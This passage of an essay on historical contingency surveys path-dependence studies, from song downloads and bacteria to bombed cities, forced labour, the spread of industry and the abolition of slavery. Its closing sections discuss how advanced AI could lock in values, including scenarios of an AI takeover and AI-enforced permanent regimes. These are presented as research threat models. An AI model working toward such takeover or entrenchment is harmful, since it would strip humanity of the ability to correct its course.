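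Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs, started with no downloads and drew its visitors from the same pool, so any large difference between the worlds must have come from who arrived when and what they happened to choose.

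The song "Lockdown" by the band 52metro ranked 26th of 48 among visitors who couldn't see other people's choices. Among visitors who could, it came first in one world and 40th in another. Quality, measured by a song's popularity when people chose independently, still mattered. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well. But a song in the top five by that measure had only about an even chance of reaching the top five in a world where people could see each other's choices.

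The way the designers laid out the site also changed how much luck mattered. In the first version of the experiment the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in the second the same songs appeared in a list with the most downloaded at the top. The list made the hits bigger and the differences between the worlds larger.

In 2008 Salganik and Watts published a harsher test that reversed the popularity ranking, so that visitors thought the least popular songs were the hits. For most songs, the false popularity or unpopularity became real. The very best songs gradually recovered. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because they spent more time listening to bad ones.

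Downloading a song in the experiment was free, and visitors had no reason to care whether their choices matched anyone else's. A company choosing software has stronger reasons to choose what others choose, but also more reason to investigate the alternatives. The experiment shows that small accidents can have large effects even among people with little at stake, but it doesn't show how long such effects would last outside a website.

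In 1988 Richard Lenski put the same strain of *E. coli* into 12 flasks and let the populations evolve separately, with a little glucose to eat each day. His team regularly froze samples so they could later revive any population's ancestors. The broth also contained citrate, which *E. coli* can't normally eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, bacteria in only one of the 12 flasks had evolved the ability to eat it.

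The change might have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time, or earlier mutations in this population might have made it possible. To find out, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski revived bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again, publishing the results in 2008. No citrate eaters appeared among 8.4 trillion cells descended from the original strain, or among 9 trillion descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later generations sometimes evolved the ability again.

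The researchers concluded that by about generation 20,000, some mutation had made the population much more likely to evolve citrate use. The population still couldn't eat citrate for more than 11,000 generations. Someone looking at the 12 flasks during that time would have had no obvious reason to pick this one, even though its history had already given it a better chance.

The broader course of evolution was much more predictable. Bacteria in all 12 flasks became better at growing on glucose and evolved larger cells. An observer in 1988 could have predicted the improved growth on glucose with some confidence, but not whether any population would evolve the ability to eat citrate, or which one.

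How much chance matters also depends on the environment. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich reported that they had repeatedly produced citrate-eating *E. coli*, sometimes in fewer than 100 generations, by growing the bacteria under conditions that strongly favoured the ability. Its evolution had looked like a rare accident in Lenski's flasks, but it was close to routine under these conditions. The two results are compatible, because Blount and his colleagues were asking whether history mattered under the conditions of the original experiment. Still, a claim that an outcome is unlikely should specify the conditions.

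### Cities after bombs and boats

Nobody can rerun a city's growth to see whether an accident had lasting effects, but wartime destruction sometimes allows a similar test. During the Second World War, American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities and destroyed almost half of their buildings. Donald Davis and David Weinstein (2002) compared how much cities shrank during the war, relative to other cities, with how they grew afterwards. If the bombing had lasting effects, badly damaged cities should have remained smaller than they would have been without it.

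The typical city regained its former relative size within about 15 years. Davis and Weinstein estimate that faster growth after the war made up for essentially all of the relative loss. Hiroshima took longer but was back on its earlier growth path by about 1975.

One explanation for the Japanese cities' recovery is geography, since a good harbour is still there after a bombing. Another is that people returned because they expected others to return, and because their land, relatives and railway lines were still there. In that case the cities were locked in, and the bombing was too weak to break the lock-in. The Japanese data alone can't distinguish these explanations, because the cities would recover in both cases.

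Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin (2012) found a better test in American towns that had lost their original advantage. At rapids and waterfalls, river traders had to unload their boats and carry the goods around, a practice called portage. Towns grew up at these sites, and some, such as Richmond in Virginia, became cities. Canals, railways and roads made portage obsolete more than a century ago.

Bleakley and Lin found that places near portage sites were still more than twice as densely populated in 2000 as otherwise similar places. If a town's size depended only on its natural advantages, these towns should have shrunk back towards the size of their neighbours. People first came for the rapids, but later arrivals came because others already lived there. This makes it more plausible that lock-in also helped the Japanese cities recover.

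Even a city's location can change if the shock is severe enough. Guy Michaels and Ferdinand Rauch compared towns in Britain and France after the fall of the western Roman Empire. Urban life in Britain largely disappeared, while many French towns survived. When towns grew again in the Middle Ages, French ones were more often on Roman sites, while British ones were more often where ships could reach them. The collapse in Britain did terrible harm, but it also allowed towns to form in new places. This mattered because water transport had become more important than the Roman roads that had determined where many of the old towns were.

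### Forced labour and the slave trade

Institutions can also have lasting effects. From 1573 to 1812, Spanish rulers forced more than 200 communities in Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their men to work in silver and mercury mines. Melissa Dell (2010) compared places just inside the system's boundary with places just outside it. Almost two centuries after the system ended, household consumption was about 25% lower inside the boundary, and stunted growth in children was about six percentage points more common.

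Dell also traced how the effect could persist. Spanish rulers discouraged large private estates inside the boundary because the owners would have competed with the mines for workers. Outside it, powerful landowners pressed the government to build roads. Places inside still have fewer roads, and their farmers are more likely to grow food only for themselves. This explains how a difference could outlast the law that created it, though it doesn't mean large estates were good for the people who worked on them.

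Nathan Nunn (2008) combined shipping records with documents about enslaved people's ethnic origins to estimate how many people traders took from each African country between 1400 and 1900. Countries that lost more people for their size were poorer in 2000. In a later article, Nunn wrote that his estimates imply that 72% of the average income gap between Africa and the rest of the world would not exist without the slave trades.

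Nunn found that the slave trade was heaviest in some of the more prosperous and densely populated areas, which counts against the objection that traders may have taken more people from places that were already poor. He also estimated the effect using each country's distance from the places where people bought slaves. That distance affected how many people traders took but should have had little direct effect on incomes today. Even so, a difference between countries can have many causes, and the 72% estimate is far more precise than this kind of evidence can justify.

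Both cases involved large injustices rather than small accidents. Taking a seventh of a community's men for more than two centuries is more like changing the rules of the urn than drawing one ball from it. The studies are therefore better evidence that such injustices have long consequences than that chance details do.

### Patterns in random noise

In 2019 the economic historian Morgan Kelly challenged much of this research in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in income, climate, religion and many other ways, so data on 100 districts may contain far fewer than 100 independent observations. Two characteristics that each change gradually from place to place will often correlate by chance.

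Kelly tested 27 studies from leading journals by replacing the historical cause in each with random noise in which nearby places had similar values. In many cases the noise explained the modern outcome better than the actual history did. When he replaced the modern outcome with noise instead, the historical cause often seemed to explain the noise too. A result that a researcher would ordinarily expect to see by chance once in thousands of attempts could be quite common.

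Defenders of the research, including the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth, replied that good studies don't rely on a single match between two maps. Researchers can also compare places on either side of a boundary, look at data from the intervening years, and check whether the proposed mechanism left other traces. Kelly's test shows that some of the statistics offered as proof are much weaker than they seem, but it doesn't show that the historical causes had no effect.

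Dell's study is less vulnerable than Nunn's because she compares nearby places and traces the effect through land ownership and roads. But it depends on one boundary in one mountainous region, and something else might also differ across that boundary. Nunn has only about 50 countries, many of them similar to their neighbours. Both effects are plausible, but I trust their direction more than their size.

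### When accidents last

An early accident has a lasting effect only if something sustains that effect and outweighs the differences between the alternatives. If each earlier buyer adds 2 points, as in the example of A and B, a technology that everybody valued 100 points more highly would beat any rival with a lead of less than 50 buyers. VHS overcame Sony's lead because customers cared a great deal about longer tapes and most eventual buyers didn't yet own a recorder. No rival keyboard offered typists a comparable improvement.

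Physical and legal arrangements can keep an effect going after people have forgotten its cause. Goldstein and colleagues list existing infrastructure among the main sources of lock-in, because people have already paid for it and alternatives are expensive. They also list laws, official procedures, and the skills and expectations of the people who carry them out. A government that wants to replace a tax system has to retrain its officials as well as pass a law.

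Case studies like David's work on QWERTY don't show how often early accidents have lasting effects, because researchers usually start with an accident that did. David chose QWERTY because the layout was still widely used. If 1,000 accidents happened in the typewriter industry and only one had effects that we can still see, historians would write about that one. Journals may add to this bias if they prefer papers that find lasting effects.

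There is also a bias in the other direction, because when an accident eliminates every alternative, people may stop noticing that there was ever a choice. Arthur gives the example of clocks. The hands of the clock that Paolo Uccello painted for Florence cathedral in 1443 turn anticlockwise, and such clocks disappeared after about 1550. Few people today would think the direction of a clock's hands needed explaining.

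Studies that count every case avoid both problems. Davis and Weinstein included cities regardless of how they fared after the war, and the Music Lab researchers tracked all 48 songs in all eight worlds. But their results apply only to bombed cities and free music downloads. How often early accidents have lasting effects depends so heavily on the strength of the feedback and the quality of the alternatives that an average for all of history would probably not be useful.

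### The chips and code behind AI

Today's AI owes something to video games. Nvidia and its rivals developed graphics chips to draw moving images, which requires many simple calculations at once. Neural networks happen to require much the same kind of computation. In 2012 researchers in Toronto trained a network called AlexNet on two gaming chips and easily won a major image-recognition contest, after which many other researchers adopted their approach.

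The computer scientist Sara Hooker called this sort of luck the hardware lottery in a 2020 essay. She argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if other ideas are better. An idea that runs badly on existing chips is expensive to test, so fewer people work on it, and chipmakers have little reason to support it. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, strengthens this effect because each tool that programmers write for it makes Nvidia's chips more useful to other programmers.

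It is hard to tell how much this has changed the course of AI, because nobody can rerun the 2010s with different chips. Google and others have built their own chips, so Nvidia could lose its position, but those chips are also best at multiplying large grids of numbers. Perhaps any successful form of AI would have needed such calculations, or perhaps cheap chips of another kind would have led researchers to systems that were easier to understand and control.

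AI may also change what ties people to a technology. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) argues that new path dependencies are forming as AI does more of the work of building software, and that control over the means of producing software is becoming more important as a result. In the 1890s, typewriter makers could change their keys cheaply but typists couldn't easily change their habits, so the makers adapted to the typists. If AI makes it cheap to rewrite software for a different chip, existing code will do less to keep companies with Nvidia. They may instead become dependent on the AI that does the rewriting, or on the few factories that can make advanced chips, since new factories take years to build.

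## What did the agricultural and industrial transitions settle, and what did they leave open?

Farming and industry changed how almost everyone lived, and they are the nearest precedents for the transition to advanced AI. Both spread across most of the world, but the societies that adopted them differed greatly in how they governed and treated people.

### What farming brought

Farming is unusually good evidence because it began many times. According to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, people in about a dozen regions independently domesticated plants and animals and settled in villages after the climate became more stable at the end of the last Ice Age. In many of these regions the population then grew quickly, and cities followed. Most societies also became more unequal as they relied more on growing food. States arose separately in Mesopotamia,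 China, Mexico and Peru, and people invented writing independently in western Eurasia, East Asia and Mesoamerica.

A well-informed visitor to a village in the Jordan valley in 9000 BCE could have predicted that farmers would probably come to outnumber their neighbours and take their land, because an acre of wheat feeds more people than an acre of hunting ground. The visitor might also have guessed that people would try to steal or tax stored grain. But nothing in the village would have suggested writing, which officials in Mesopotamia developed more than 5,000 years later to keep accounts.

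Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, tested how regular the pattern was. They chose 30 areas around the world, three in each of ten regions. In each region, centralised states appeared early in one area, late in another and in between in the third. They recorded every political unit that had held each area at 100-year intervals, from the beginnings of farming to as late as 1900, which gave them 414 societies, from independent villages to empires. Research assistants and specialists coded 51 variables for each society, such as whether it had professional judges, and the researchers combined these into nine broader characteristics. Three measure size, and the others are levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing and record-keeping, types of literature, and money.

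All nine characteristics tended to rise and fall together, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. A single score, a weighted sum of the nine chosen to capture as much of the variation between societies as possible, accounted for 77% of that variation. If the characteristics had been unrelated, the best such score would have accounted for little more than a ninth (11%).

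They also checked whether the relationships held on continents that had developed separately. They estimated how the characteristics go together in nine regions, then used those relationships to predict the characteristics of societies in the tenth. On their measure of accuracy, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The typical score was 0.91 for North America and 0.53 for Europe, but only 0.08 for Southeast Asia. Some of the poor results come from regions with very few societies to predict. Southeast Asia had eight, and Oceania and Australia together had one.

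### Problems with the data

Evidence about ancient societies is patchy, and about 3,700 of the 21,000 entries in the Seshat databank were missing. Turchin and colleagues filled the gaps many times with different plausible values to see how much the results depended on the values chosen. They acknowledge that much of the coding required judgement, and they published their reasoning so that others could challenge it.

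Gaps like these can undermine a study's findings. In 2021, several of the same researchers retracted a paper in *Nature* about whether belief in moralising gods came before or after large states. Critics had shown that its main result depended on treating missing evidence of such beliefs as evidence that nobody held them. The 2018 study didn't make that mistake, but few researchers have checked it against other data. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, found eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which used Seshat. In one of them, *The two types of society* (2020), Miranda and Freeman sorted 271 past societies into two broad types and wrote that the field needs repeated studies to find out whether such results survive a change of method or data.

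Even if the data are sound, they show only that certain features tend to occur together, not that every society will acquire them. Height and shoe size are also correlated, but that doesn't mean everyone will grow tall.

### Delays, reversals and differences

The Middle East had farms for about 5,000 years before it had states. People in the highlands of New Guinea have farmed for at least 7,000 years but had formed no states when Europeans arrived. Most of the areas that Turchin and colleagues studied also went through declines, some of them steep. The Greeks lost writing for about four centuries after their palaces burned down around 1200 BCE. In North America, the city of Cahokia grew up near modern St Louis in the eleventh century and was empty by about 1400.

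*The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that increases in social complexity have been more common than decreases. One reason may be that people keep some of what they have learned after a collapse. Italians still had writing and coins after the fall of Rome, which would have made it easier to build large states again. Growth also tended to come in sudden jumps after long periods with little change. A forecaster could therefore have correctly predicted that complexity would increase but been wrong about the date by a thousand years.

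Some large states lacked features that seem essential when judged by other states. The Inca ruled perhaps ten million people without writing or money. They kept records on knotted cords and collected taxes in labour.

The complexity score also leaves out much of what mattered to the people who lived in these societies. It counts judges and full-time priests but doesn't record whom the law protected or what the priests taught. Egyptians treated their king as a god, while archaeologists have found no clear sign of kings in the great cities of the Indus valley. Chinese families traced descent through fathers, and the Asante of West Africa traced it through mothers. Our visitor to the Jordan valley might have predicted that large farming societies would have priests, but could not have predicted the teachings of a religion such as Buddhism.

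### Growth, births and wages

Industrialisation began independently only once, in Britain in the late eighteenth century. Every later country could copy Britain, so nobody knows how a second independent industrial revolution would have turned out. But we can see which results recurred as industry spread to very different places. Belgium, the United States and Germany followed Britain within a few decades, Japan from the 1870s, South Korea from the 1960s and China from the 1980s, and all of them became much richer.

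Birth rates also fell almost everywhere. Women worldwide had about five children each in 1950 and have fewer than 2.5 today. In Iran, under a government of conservative clerics, the figure fell from more than six in the early 1980s to about two some twenty years later. Almost nobody foresaw the worldwide decline when industrialization began. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that people who became better off would have more children until they were poor again. That was a fair summary of the history he knew, so even the best-informed people of a period can fail to foresee an outcome that nearly every society later shares.

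Wages in Britain also surprised them. Allen (2009) calculates in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

| Period | Yearly growth in output per worker | Yearly growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
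| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in an 1845 book. Engels described the previous decades well, but wages were starting to rise at about the time he wrote. The leading economists were also wrong about where wages were heading. David Ricardo and Malthus expected population growth to hold them down, and Karl Marx expected machines to do so by replacing workers.

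The lesson of the pause depends on whether it was an accident. Some historians blame bad harvests, the wars against Napoleon, and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen thinks the pause was part of how industrial growth worked. New machinery made capital more valuable, so the return on it rose from about 10% a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved and invested much of their profit. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, wages rose along with output. If he is right, workers would probably have had to wait for higher wages even without the wars and the Corn Laws.

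Gregory Clark believes that wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen's sources suggest, so workers gained the most. Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy, but finds that their share of national income hardly changed. Both can be true if the goods workers bought, such as bread, rose in price relative to the goods they made, such as cloth. Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is not an example of labour-saving technology badly reducing workers' share of income.

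According to Allen's figures, a British worker who started work in 1800 and stopped in 1830 would have seen no lasting rise in wages. A forecast in 1800 that industry would make British workers better off would have been correct, but the lasting gains came after this worker had stopped working.

### Liberal, fascist and communist industry

By the 1930s industrial countries had at least three rival forms of government. The political scientist Samuel Huntington counted only 12 democracies worldwide in 1942. Someone who had studied only industrial technology could not have predicted that year which form would spread.

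Fascism's defeat in the Second World War is weak evidence about how well it suited an industrial economy. Germany, Italy and Japan were fighting a coalition with far more people and factories, and the communist Soviet Union did most of the fighting against the German army. If Hitler had not invaded it in 1941, the war might have lasted much longer or ended differently. In Spain, which stayed out of the war, Francisco Franco's dictatorship survived until 1975 and presided over some of the fastest economic growth in Europe.

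Communism lost an economic contest, but for a long time experts couldn't predict that it would. The 1961 edition of Paul Samuelson's economics textbook, the most widely used in America, suggested that Soviet output might overtake American output as early as 1984. Later editions postponed the date. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, some people concluded that every industrial society would become a liberal democracy. China has since become the world's second-largest economy under a communist party that adopted markets and kept its monopoly on power. Industrial societies seem to need markets to some extent to become rich, but so far they haven't needed free elections.

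### Two divided countries

Germany and Korea come closer to an experiment, because foreign armies split each country in 1945 and the halves then lived under different systems. Two American officers chose Korea's dividing line, the 38th parallel, in about half an hour, using a *National Geographic* map.

North Korea started with most of the peninsula's heavy industry and electricity, while the South was mainly farmland. Both became dictatorships, and their incomes were probably similar until around 1970. South Korea became a democracy in 1987, and its income per person is now nearly thirty times the North's, by the Bank of Korea's estimates. An observer in 1970 might reasonably have expected the two to stay alike. They have converged in some respects, since both have nuclear reactors and mobile phones, and women in both have too few children to keep the population steady, but after eighty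 years they have not become more alike in how they are governed.

East and West Germany also grew apart, although less dramatically. They reunited because the Soviet Union declined to use force in 1989 and West Germany absorbed the East, not because their systems had gradually converged. Output per person in the East has since risen from less than half the western level to about three-quarters. Attitudes have changed more slowly. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found in 2007 that people from the East were more likely to want the state to provide for them, and estimated that this difference would take 20 to 40 years to disappear. In the 2025 federal election, the far-right party Alternative for Germany came first in all five eastern states and in none of the western ones.

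The two halves of Germany were never identical. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed in 2020 that the future East Germany already had more industrial workers, fewer churchgoers and more women in paid work before the war. Millions of people, many of them young and educated, also moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Some differences that look like effects of communism therefore predate it or result from who left. The gap between the Koreas is so large that such differences could explain only a small part of it.

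### Would slavery have ended anyway?

Most large farming societies had slaves, and for thousands of years hardly anyone proposed abolishing slavery altogether. No country legally permits it today. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that slavery could have remained widespread and legal to this day.

His argument draws heavily on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose book *Moral Capital* traces how the British campaign against the slave trade began. Wyman-McCarthy (2023) writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that most Britons who thought about the trade at all in the eighteenth century would have considered it an unalterable fact of life. In the late 1780s a small group in London began to campaign against it. Within a few years, people were petitioning Parliament from all over the country and boycotting slave-grown sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807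 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire.

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown thinks that it took a change in politics, not only better values, to start the campaign against slavery. Many people had long believed that slavery was wrong and had done nothing about it, much as many people today are uneasy about factory farming but eat meat. During the American Revolution, the Americans blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters, so powerful people began arguing about it. After losing the war, some of the British elite wondered what had gone wrong with their empire. If the colonies had stayed in the empire, Brown thinks, American and Caribbean slaveholders would probably have been too sensitive about interference for London to regulate slavery.

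The best-known argument that abolition was inevitable is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies had become less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) showed that the colonies were still doing well when Britain banned the slave trade, which, according to The New York Review of Books, undercut a vital part of Williams's case. Abolition was also expensive. The government paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 40% of its annual spending, and suppressing other countries' slave trades cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for six decades. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Brown said he knew of no slaveholders in the Americas who had given up slavery because it no longer paid.

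A stronger argument is that machines might eventually have made slavery unprofitable, even if they hadn't by 1833. MacAskill replies that mechanical cotton picking became common in the American South only after the Second World War, and that people have also used slaves as servants, clerks, craftsmen and soldiers, and for sex. Industrial states have also used forced labour. Nazi Germany used about 11 million forced labourers, who at the peak made up a quarter of its workforce. Mechanisation would probably have reduced the number of slaves, but there is little reason to think it would have led every government to ban slavery.

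Other arguments rely on changing values. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Brown, suggested that people turn against slavery as they become richer and better educated. Brown answered that the richest countries in eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, and so was ancient Rome. A subtler argument is that people who believe in equal rights will find it harder and harder to defend owning someone. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) gives the example of William Henry Brisbane, a Baptist minister and slaveholder in South Carolina. In 1835 he read an attack on slavery and found that he couldn't refute it without giving up his republican principles. He kept defending slavery for a while but later became an abolitionist. Most slaveholders never became abolitionists, and the United States took 89 years to abolish slavery after proclaiming that all men were created equal.

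If abolition had been likely anyway, we might expect people to have turned against slavery independently in several places. MacAskill instead sees a single movement that spread from Britain. France had thinkers who condemned slavery, but the founder of its abolitionist society got the idea after visiting London. Brown adds that no country abolished slavery without British pressure or the example Britain had set.

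Slavery also faced challenges outside the British abolition campaign. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777 and Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, several years before the London campaign began. Slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose up in 1791 and freed themselves. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, criticises MacAskill for giving so much attention to moral campaigners and so little to revolution and war, and points out that many cultures never had slavery. Korea's government, with no British involvement, freed about 66,000 of its own hereditary bondsmen in 1801, although historians disagree about whether to call them slaves, and taxes may have mattered more than morals. These cases suggest that slavery could be ended in more than one way. They don't show that it would have ended everywhere, and without British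 naval power it could easily have lasted much longer in Brazil or Cuba.

Brown's own claims are more careful than some summaries of his work. He told 80,000 Hours that an organised movement against slavery was unlikely to start, but that once one existed, some kind of legal attack on slavery was far more likely. In the other interview he denied that today's worldwide ban was inevitable, but added that he wasn't calling it unlikely or highly contingent. Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown stresses the unusual historical moment, while MacAskill stresses the choices of activists. If Brown is right about the moment, equally determined campaigners fifty years earlier might have failed.

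Nobody at the time could have known how likely abolition was. In 1750 the slave trade was growing and no movement opposed it. A forecaster who extrapolated from the previous thousand years would have predicted that slavery would continue.

### Critical junctures

In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that small differences between institutions usually matter little until a large shock, which they call a critical juncture, upsets the existing balance of power. Societies that were nearly alike may then respond in opposite ways, and the gap between them widens.

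Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century. Lords in both western and eastern Europe relied on serfs, who owed them labour and could not freely leave. The plague made workers scarce. In England, Parliament passed a law in 1351 to hold wages at their old level, but peasants could get better terms by moving to another lord, and serfdom faded over the next two centuries. In the east, lords used their power to tie peasants more tightly to the land, and serfdom grew harsher. Russia did not free its serfs until 1861. Acemoglu and Robinson think the difference arose because western peasants were slightly better organised, western towns were slightly stronger, and eastern lords were slightly more powerful.

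The theory explains why scarce labour alone doesn't determine the outcome. Scarcity gives workers more bargaining power, but it also gives lords more reason to stop them from leaving. Which effect prevails depends on whether workers or lords can force the other side to give way.

The main objection to the theory of critical junctures is that historians can identify them only in hindsight. Any two societies differ in many small ways, and after they diverge it is easy to find a difference that seems to explain the divergence. If serfdom had persisted in England and declined in Poland, someone could have attributed this to England's unusually strong monarchy. To be useful for forecasting, the theory would have to specify in advance which shocks count as critical junctures and which differences will matter.

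The example has problems. The worst tightening of serfdom in the east came more than a century after the plague, when landowners were growing grain to sell to western cities, so trade may have mattered more than the plague. Its severity may also have differed between the two regions. A 2022 study of ancient pollen by Adam Izdebski and colleagues found that farming in much of Poland carried on as usual through the plague years but shrank sharply in parts of France and Italy. If far fewer people died in Poland, its lords and peasants faced a different shock from those in the west.

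### Two or three cases

Even if a feature appeared in both the agricultural and industrial transitions, that would be only modest evidence that it will recur with AI. If the first two draws from the Pólya urn are both red, the chance that the third is red is 3/4. We could be roughly that confident that the feature will recur if we knew nothing else and thought the three transitions were alike. For some features, such as human survival, the past record is also poor evidence because nobody could have observed the alternative.

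Farming began in about a dozen places, so it offers more than one case. But the regularities that Turchin and colleagues found emerged over thousands of years, during which societies could fail, copy each other or conquer their neighbours. Turchin and colleagues think competition between groups, especially war, may have driven the growth of large states. The transition to advanced AI may take only decades and involve the whole world at once. That would leave less time for competition to eliminate arrangements that work badly, and no separate region where people could try something else.

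The biggest difference is that both earlier transitions still depended on human workers. On Allen's account, British wages eventually rose because employers with plenty of machines still had to hire people to run them. English peasants gained after the Black Death because their lords couldn't farm without them. If AI can do all the work, more investment need not raise wages, and a shortage of people would give the survivors no bargaining power. Anyone who expects wages to stall and then recover again therefore has to explain the recovery without relying on demand for human labour.

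## Could advanced AI make early choices permanent?

The effects that Dell found in Peru had lasted almost two centuries after the forced labour ended, but humanity might survive for millions of years. A common view is that the effects of what people do now will wash out over such periods. In *Better Futures*, the series of essays that includes *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill (2025) defines an action's effects as having washed out by some date if the action makes no predictable difference, or only a negligible one, to how good the world is after that date. Such an action can still have consequences. Someone who misses a train today may change which people are alive in the year 5000, but nobody can predict whether that will make the world better or worse.

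In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel claims that nothing anyone can do now will have a predictable effect in a billion years that is worth considering. Suppose a donation starts a chain of events that would make the distant future better. In any century, someone might undo the good it did, or the same good might have happened by then anyway. If the chance of this is 50% a century, the chance that the chain lasts a billion years is less than one in a number with a million zeros. Even if the chance is only 1% every million years, the chain has about a 0.004% chance of lasting that long.

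Schwitzgebel also doubts that anyone can tell which actions would help. He uses the example of a nuclear war that had a 5% chance of killing everyone, but would frighten any survivors into cutting the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century for the next 10,000 years. Humanity's chance of lasting those 10,000 years would rise from 13.3% to 14.0%. The example shows how easily people can invent stories about the distant future and attach numbers to them, with no good way to check which story is right. He is much more willing to plan for the next thousand years.

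Many people who accept the washing-out objection make an exception for extinction because it is permanent. MacAskill thinks this exception is weaker than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of space. Human extinction might then leave our region empty only about a quarter of the time. An AI that wiped out humanity would probably build a civilisation too. So anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be bad in the long run is already comparing one civilisation with another, and has no obvious reason not to compare a world led by the United States with one led by China. This is a good reply to people who make an exception for extinction, but it doesn't answer Schwitzgebel, who doesn't make that exception.

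### What counts as lock-in

Schwitzgebel's calculations assume that the risk of losing an effect never changes. If the risk falls fast enough, the effect can last indefinitely. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI could make this possible, because people could use it to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They focus on whether this is feasible and say much less about how likely anyone is to do it.

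They use "lock-in" neutrally to mean an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. The uncertainty is that of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. Real observers have only one to watch, so people could pass the moment of lock-in without noticing.

Other writers define lock-in as a state that nobody can leave. MacAskill prefers the definition based on uncertainty, because a ruler who could step down tomorrow but certainly won't has still settled who rules. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this definition. It treats a society that rashly fixes its first idea the same as one that has debated so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

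They worry most about the lock-in of values. Values are locked in worldwide when everyone with power holds values from a much narrower range than before and is very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Leaders and laws could still change, but the people in charge would keep wanting the same sorts of things.

### Rulers who never have to hand over

Few values in history have lasted even a thousand years, but MacAskill argues that past change is no reason to expect change to continue. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it drops into a slot and stays there. He thinks several causes of past change could end after AGI, including governments' dependence on people.

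A constitution's meaning depends on the judges who interpret it, and a regime can fall because its soldiers refuse to shoot. A government with AGI could train an AI to enforce its constitution, give it control over robotic soldiers and police, and store copies of the original AI in many places. If a case was unclear, or if the working AI seemed to have changed, officials could start one of the stored copies and ask it what to do. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution. Two countries could similarly bind themselves to a treaty if each could check that the other's military AIs would uphold it. These arrangements all require AI that reliably adopts the goals its makers intend, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

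Storing the goals accurately is the easy part. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among nine copies has about a 1 in 80 million chance of being wrong. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the government would have to keep them far apart.

Technology might also remove death as a cause of change. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Software doesn't age, and medicine might stop people from ageing. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could copy his own mind and who filled the Politburo, the army and the police with the copies.

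Long life preserves a ruler's values only if the ruler keeps those values and stays in power. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. Presumably most dictators lose power before old age would remove them. Immortality would matter much more for a ruler who was already safe from coups.

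Even without immortality, rulers might be able to choose what their successors believe. Until now, parents and schools have had only limited influence over the next generation's values. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs, whose makers will choose their preferences. A dictator whose subjects all sincerely approved of the regime would not need secret police. Values could also become fixed without a dictator, if people everywhere designed new beings to share the moral views of the time. Moral progress might then stop, if it depends on new people reconsidering old questions. The argument assumes that makers can set preferences precisely and that few of them would choose to leave their creations free to disagree.

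People also change their minds, but MacAskill thinks they might one day be able to prevent this. Someone with enough control over their own brain or code could make their faith immune to evidence, or prove their loyalty to a party by making it irreversible. A wish to obey a particular teacher could include a wish to keep that wish, which would make it very hard to undo. This would affect the whole future only if people with lasting power used the technique on themselves. It is hard to guess whether they would, although social pressure might push them towards it.

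### Fewer shocks from outside

New technology has often upset the existing order, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. At technological maturity there would be almost nothing important left to invent, so this source of change would disappear. That assumes that discoveries do run out, and that whoever is in power survives until they do. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant government might be secure sooner, if its lead were so large that no new invention would let a weak rival overtake it.

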